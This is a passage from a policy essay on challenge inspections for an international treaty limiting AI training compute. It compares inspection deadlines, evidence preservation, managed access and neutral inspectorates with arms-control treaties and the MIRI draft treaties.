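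Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to justify an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead even on weak evidence unless the council finds the request frivolous or abusive. The MIRI drafts require "credible information" and leave the council to decide what that means. In a council of two, either member can always reject information about its own sites as not credible. A small panel of technical experts could apply the standard more fairly, if it had to decide within a few hours and only a large majority of the council could overrule it.

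Besides the suspensions described earlier, the test-ban treaty lets the council charge a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request for the secretariat's preparations. This is fair in principle, but the fee would be trivial for the United States and China, the countries best able to harass each other, and might well be a burden for a poor country with one good informant. Suspending the right to request inspections would hurt a great power more, but it could also stop that country from acting on solid evidence a month later.

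The council should penalise a state for inventing evidence or hiding what it knew, but never only because inspectors found nothing. A government that asks for an inspection only when it is 67% sure will be wrong one time in three. If it is penalised each time it is wrong, it will wait until it is nearly certain, and by then the training run may be over. States have been so reluctant to request challenge inspections that the treaty's drafters should probably worry more about discouraging requests than about punishing the occasional bad one.

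Reviewing inspections afterward is a better way to prevent abuse than voting on them beforehand, because it doesn't delay the inspectors and the council can take its time. The council can compare what the requesting state claimed with what the inspectors found, and look for a pattern over several years. One fruitless request proves little, but six against the same company, each based on an anonymous tip, would be hard to explain as good-faith mistakes. The review only works if the accused state can't veto the result. Under the newer MIRI draft, the United States could veto any finding that it had harassed China.

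### Checks on the supervisory body

An inspectorate that starts inspections itself has less reason than a state to abuse them. It has no rival to harass, gains nothing from commercial secrets and has no territory whose inspection it might retaliate for. But governments can give it selective information, and some of its staff may report to their home governments. So it also needs checks, though not necessarily the same ones as states do.

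The strictest check on the technical staff is to give them no power to call for an inspection when they suspect a violation, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI drafts let the staff raise a suspicion, but then put it to the same vote as a state's request. This removes most of the benefit of involving the staff, because governments still have to take sides in the council. In the newer draft, the United States or China could veto any inspection the staff proposed, even one on its own territory.

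The cap of 20 is also a poor fit, because both drafts count every challenge inspection in a country towards it, regardless of who prompted the inspection. An inspection that the staff proposed in February could use up one that a government needed in November. A separate allowance for the supervisory body would solve this.

A blocking vote seems a reasonable compromise for undeclared sites. The staff would publish their criteria in advance, name the site and give the council their reasons. The inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the members objected, and the suspected state could not vote. The staff shouldn't need a vote to inspect declared sites, where states have already agreed to regular visits. Charging the staff for a bad inspection would only move money within the organisation, so an outside auditor could instead check each year whether they had applied their criteria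 evenly.

Governments could still punish an inspectorate that annoyed them. In the newer MIRI draft, the council appoints the Director-General for four years and may renew the appointment once. The council decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could refuse a second term. The two countries also provide the regular budget and must agree on it. Under the book's treaty, all members contribute, and ten of the fifteen council members must agree to appoint or dismiss a Director-General, so one angry government could do much less damage. A single non-renewable term would protect the Director-General even better, but a good one would have to leave after four years.

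## How fast inspectors must arrive, and what they may see

After a council approves an inspection, inspectors still have to travel to the country, reach the building and agree with the host on what they may look at. The suspected chips can keep running in the meantime. Inspectors following a timetable that works for a chemical plant may reach a data centre after an illegal model is finished.

### From the request to the open door

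| Procedure | Decision | Time until inspectors get in |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site | Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours after the team lands |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared sites | Same | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to about 27 hours after the team lands |
| Test-ban treaty | Council has 96 hours to approve | Team lands within 6 days of the request, then travels to the area |
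| IAEA complementary access | The agency decides | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours at some declared sites |
| MIRI drafts | Council must approve, with no deadline | Host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision |

Most of the 108 hours in the Chemical Weapons Convention are for negotiating the boundary of the inspected site. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the requesting state draws a line around the site it wants inspected. If the host rejects that line, it has 24 hours after the inspectors land to propose another, which must enclose all of the first. The host must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. The two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's line stands. The host must still give access within the area originally requested, so it can use the dispute to delay the inspection but not to exclude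 a building.

At most declared sites, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and attend a briefing of no more than three hours. For routine visits, the host must get the team to the site within 12 hours of its landing, according to the American Chemical Society.

Travel can cause delays that no treaty mentions. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical complex. The secretariat wanted to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines flew there daily, each had ten free seats per flight, and no charter plane was available. The full team would have needed flights spread over two days. Real trial inspections had not had this problem because they used teams of about ten.

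A compute treaty could avoid flying inspectors in by keeping them permanently in the United States and China. It could also settle in advance whom each country will admit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the secretariat sends members the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, and each state confirms in writing that it accepts them. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every registered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but a government could put a hidden cluster somewhere more remote.

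### How long a banned run takes

If an H100 sustains about 40% of its top 16-bit speed, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the time needed to reach the limit in the MIRI draft is:

seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A thousand chips would take about 29 days, and ten thousand would take about 69 hours. MIRI's assumptions give shorter times of 12 days and 28 hours. The longer times would apply to a developer who is less skilled or prefers 16-bit arithmetic.

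Both sets of figures assume that all the chips work on a single run without interruption and are connected well enough to work together. They also assume 2025 algorithms, and better ones would shorten the run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be too slow to interrupt a run on the larger cluster. Suppose a state requests an inspection of an undeclared site the moment the run begins, and the team lands as soon as the 12 hours' notice is up. If the host delays access for as long as the Convention allows, inspectors get in 120 hours after the request. By then, 10,000 chips could have finished the run and left the operator two days to clear up. A run on 1,000 chips would be only about a sixth complete after 120 hours, so inspectors could interrupt it if a state requested the inspection within the first three weeks.

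The clusters that finish a training run fastest are also the easiest to notice, perhaps even during construction, so inspectors could arrive before the run starts. A cluster of 1,000 chips is harder to find, but its run takes longer, so inspectors have more time to find it.

The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models, is much harder to police. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days and 10,000 in seven hours. None of the procedures in the table would reliably get inspectors into an undeclared site within seven hours. For this kind of breach, the supervisory body would have to rely on instruments already in place or on evidence left after the run.

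### Asking questions while the chips run

A clarification stage lengthens the delay if it comes before the inspection. The MIRI draft allows five days for an explanation, but 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in three. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, in which 1,000 chips could complete about a third of a run.

Negotiators of the test-ban treaty faced a similar problem, because some traces of a nuclear explosion soon disappear. According to FAS, some states wanted to require questions and technical evaluation before the council could decide on an inspection. Others feared that the traces would disappear before inspectors arrived. Under the compromise, the Director-General asks the suspected state for an explanation while the council considers the request. If that state stalls, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer would have prevented.

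A compute treaty should copy this arrangement with shorter deadlines. Because an unnecessary trip is a much smaller problem than an undetected training run, the supervisory body could send its questions and inspectors at the same time, and call the inspectors back if the answers were convincing.

### What can disappear before inspectors arrive

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that verification should ideally reveal a breach before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Inspectors who arrive after a training run has finished are too late for that, though they may still be able to prove the breach and help other states take control of the chips.

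The finished model is the easiest thing to remove. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another country in under three minutes. The operator can then delete the original, the checkpoints and the job logs.

Chips take longer to move. A thousand H100s in the common eight-chip servers make 125 machines, which would probably fit in a few lorries, while 10,000 chips would need a convoy. The power lines, transformers and cooling plant would mostly have to stay. They would suggest that the building had housed a data centre, but would not show what kind of chips it had used. The electricity company might still have its meter readings, and the people who worked there would remember their work.

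If the chips are still in the building, the unregistered cluster is itself a breach, but proving that a training run took place is harder. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect an unauthorised run at a data centre only if its chips kept logs of their activity. Such chips would have to be installed before the breach, and a government planning a secret cluster would look for older chips.

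The MIRI draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and states may not destroy any without supervision. A government therefore couldn't account for missing registered chips just by saying they had failed and been scrapped.

Treaties also include rules to stop evidence from leaving while inspectors are on their way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's landing. Since the host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the landing, it can have a full day in which it doesn't have to keep a record. Inspectors then take over the monitoring at the boundary and may search departing vehicles, within limits negotiated with the host, but not people or private cars. This exemption is reasonable at a chemical plant, where the evidence may be tanks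 and pipes, but it would be a serious gap at a data centre.

The MIRI draft is stricter. It lets other states watch the site during the 24 hours before access and inspect any person or vehicle that leaves. But their officials would have to be nearby, and the clause doesn't mention network cables, so someone inside could still send the model out over one.

A treaty could require the host to isolate the building as soon as it learns of the inspection, by disconnecting it from outside networks and stopping all computing jobs. The operator should leave the disks untouched and avoid cutting the power without warning, since that would erase anything held only in working memory. Isolation would be a heavy burden on an innocent company with customers to serve, so it should last hours rather than days, and the company should get compensation if inspectors find nothing. Isolation also depends on the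 host's cooperation. A government running the illegal project itself might copy the model before disconnecting the building.

At declared sites, the supervisory body may be able to stop a run without sending inspectors. The MIRI draft lets the technical body order a pause in a monitored run if it sees worrying capabilities. The draft also lists remote switches that would let the council disable chips when it can't verify compliance, though nobody has shown that such switches would withstand tampering by a state.

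### Which trigger is fastest

When a government has to request an inspection, the delay begins before it contacts the supervisory body. Analysts have to persuade their superiors, intelligence services have to decide what they can reveal, and diplomats will want to discuss the consequences. In the workshop's scenario, the National Security Council recommended the inspection and the president made the decision. These steps could easily take a week, more than twice as long as a training run on 10,000 chips.

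An inspectorate acting on its own initiative can skip most of this, because its analysts and inspectors work in the same organisation. Under the IAEA's rules for complementary access, they can move within a day. The MIRI drafts are much slower because they send the staff's proposals to the council, which has no deadline for deciding.

An automatic trigger doesn't need a decision by a government or council. Suppose one fires after 12 hours of heavy traffic between 10,000 chips at a declared site, and inspectors based nearby give two hours' notice. They would be inside after 14 hours, with about a fifth of the run complete. This is the only trigger that could reliably interrupt such a fast run, but it can't detect runs at undeclared clusters, which have no instruments.

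Inspection by invitation can be the fastest or slowest way to get access, because the host chooses when inspectors arrive. An honest operator could admit them the same afternoon, without any dispute over the boundaries of the inspection, but a dishonest one could wait until the training run had ended.

For hidden sites, inspections that staff start themselves are likely to be quickest, if the staff don't have to wait for a vote. Inspections requested by states are slower but can still find the chips.

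### Managed access in a data centre

Once inspectors arrive, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host limit what they see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings rather than visit them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has no prohibited use, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

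British officials tested these methods at their own government's sites. They concluded that they could offer inspectors some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings, but only after careful preparation. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, because the inspectors felt they were being led. Preparation takes time, and a challenge inspection can last at most 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

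These methods work less well in a data centre than at a chemical plant, where the computers are mostly incidental and inspectors can do without them. The computers in a data centre are the main evidence, so a host that covers the servers and logs off the terminals to protect its secrets also hides most of what the inspectors came to check.

The secrets are also unusually valuable. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, has the model. An inspector who leaked an illegal model's weights would spread the model the treaty was meant to prevent. Customer data belong to people and companies who never agreed to an inspection, some of them in other countries. Military users may not want a rival to know that they use the site. The same chips may handle model weights, customer data and military work in a single day, so the host can't protect the secrets by locking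 one room and opening the others.

How much inspectors need to see depends on what they are trying to find out. In an undeclared building, they mainly have to establish whether it contains more than 16 linked H100s. The host could cover the screens and labels while the inspectors walked the aisles, counted servers and opened a few at random to identify the chips. They could do this in an afternoon without reading any files. At a declared site, the inspectors already know about the chips, and the dispute will probably be about how they have been used. Inspectors then need records of the work, and perhaps the code and checkpoints.

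So deep access is least necessary at hidden sites, where speed matters most. A treaty could therefore set two deadlines. Inspectors would get a quick look at the hardware within hours. The two sides would then have several days to negotiate access to records, while the machines remained isolated.

For training runs a state has reported, the MIRI draft gives the technical body's staff supervised access to the data, requires a log of what they open, and forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building. For challenge inspections, it requires only that inspectors take "absolute care" with sensitive information, a standard that a host would want defined before giving anyone access to its servers.

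### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

Even counting chips gives a rival useful information. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as a reason arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument in War on the Rocks, states need enough transparency to judge whether an adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside and has to enter facilities where forbidden and permitted work go on together.

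This can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose, for example, that China would feel reassured only if its inspectors could enter at least 60% of American data halls, while the United States thinks that opening more than 40% would expose its military planning. No figure satisfies both, so there is no treaty, even if neither intends to cheat. Better technology could help by letting inspectors learn more from each hall or by exposing less military information to them.

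For training compute, the most obvious vulnerability is the location of the chips, since a complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in a few known places, where they are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. But military planners in Beijing or Washington would recognise that the register could also be used in a war unrelated to AI.

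According to Daley, negotiations on an inspection system for biological weapons failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, which were harder to settle because the technology is so closely tied to ordinary industry.

Inspection was easier under the INF Treaty, which allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of certain former missile factories. Without entering the factory, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This worked because a missile is big, so inspectors could look for one at the gate and learn little about anything else. An AI model has no distinctive size or weight, so inspectors could not find one this way.

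### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley turns Coe and Vaynman's problem into a design requirement, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, both technically and institutionally, and the inspected state must be able to check that it does. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't have seen isn't enough.

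A sealed device could add up the traffic between chips in a hall, compare it with the agreed limit, and send the supervisory body only "below" or "above". The host would keep a copy of every message. As long as the hall stayed below the limit, the messages would all be identical, and an analyst would learn almost nothing except that the device was working. Sending a traffic reading every minute would be a worse design, because analysts could use the readings to reconstruct the laboratory's working schedule.

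This design would protect secrets without delaying the alarm. Sending monthly averages would also protect them, but a three-day run could end weeks before the next report. It would be difficult to get both sides to trust the device. The supervisory body must believe that the host hasn't tampered with it, and the host must believe that it contains no hidden transmitter.

Daley points out that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from its stored data with future AI systems as well as present ones. A table of chip failures that seems harmless now might reveal much more in five years. A treaty could require the supervisory body to delete raw readings after a few weeks, but the body would then have less data to review if a suspicion arose later.

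Daley considers it conjecture that anyone can build a system for advanced AI that separates evidence from secrets well enough to withstand a hostile state. Until someone builds one, inspectors will have to choose between seeing too little to be sure and seeing more than the host can safely show.

### A neutral body or a rival's inspectors

States might accept deeper inspections if the inspectors didn't work for a rival. The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to reflect this reasoning, since it bars citizens of the requesting and inspected states from joining a challenge inspection team. The requesting state may propose an observer, but the host can refuse, and the final report then records the refusal (Article IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). British officials reminded hosts that the inspectors represent the whole organisation and not the accuser.

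A neutral body can also filter what it passes on. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state sees a draft of the inspection report and has 48 hours to identify information it considers irrelevant and wants kept inside the secretariat. The Director-General must adopt the state's proposed changes "wherever possible". A rival's own inspectors could hardly offer that protection, because they would already have told their government what they saw.

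But neutral inspectors are still citizens of some country. In the workshop's scenario, two people from the suspected state already worked for the secretariat, one of them as an inspector. An AI inspectorate would need American and Chinese experts, and each government would worry about what the other's experts told people at home. According to Scher and colleagues, IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, which should help, though a state that recruited an inspector as a spy would presumably also protect the inspector from those penalties.

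History doesn't clearly show that states reveal more to neutral bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases under the INF Treaty, and under START they exchanged nearly all the data their missiles transmitted in test flights. Each got the same access in return, which may have mattered more than neutrality. American law also lets the president refuse even the neutral inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of these cases compares the two kinds of inspector at the same site, and in the British trials Britain was testing itself.

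Using inspectors from neutral countries probably helps most with commercial secrets. A Chinese company might show its job logs to a Brazilian or Swiss inspector but not to an American one who might later work for a competitor. Neutrality should help less with military secrets, because governments hide those from nearly everyone.

The two MIRI drafts differ on who carries out challenge inspections. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, officials of the international agency do. The later draft requires only that both the accused and the accuser approve the inspectors. It also undermines the technical body's value as a filter. The body may ask for copies of a model during a monitored run, including the finished version, and it must share everything with the United States and China. Read literally, this duty means that a Chinese company's model could reach the US government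 through the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend that, since they want sensitive information kept to a minimum. A narrower rule would let the technical body share its findings and measurements with both powers but keep any model at the site where the operator trained it. Either government could ask the inspectors to repeat a test there if it doubted a finding, and its own expert could watch the result but not handle the model.
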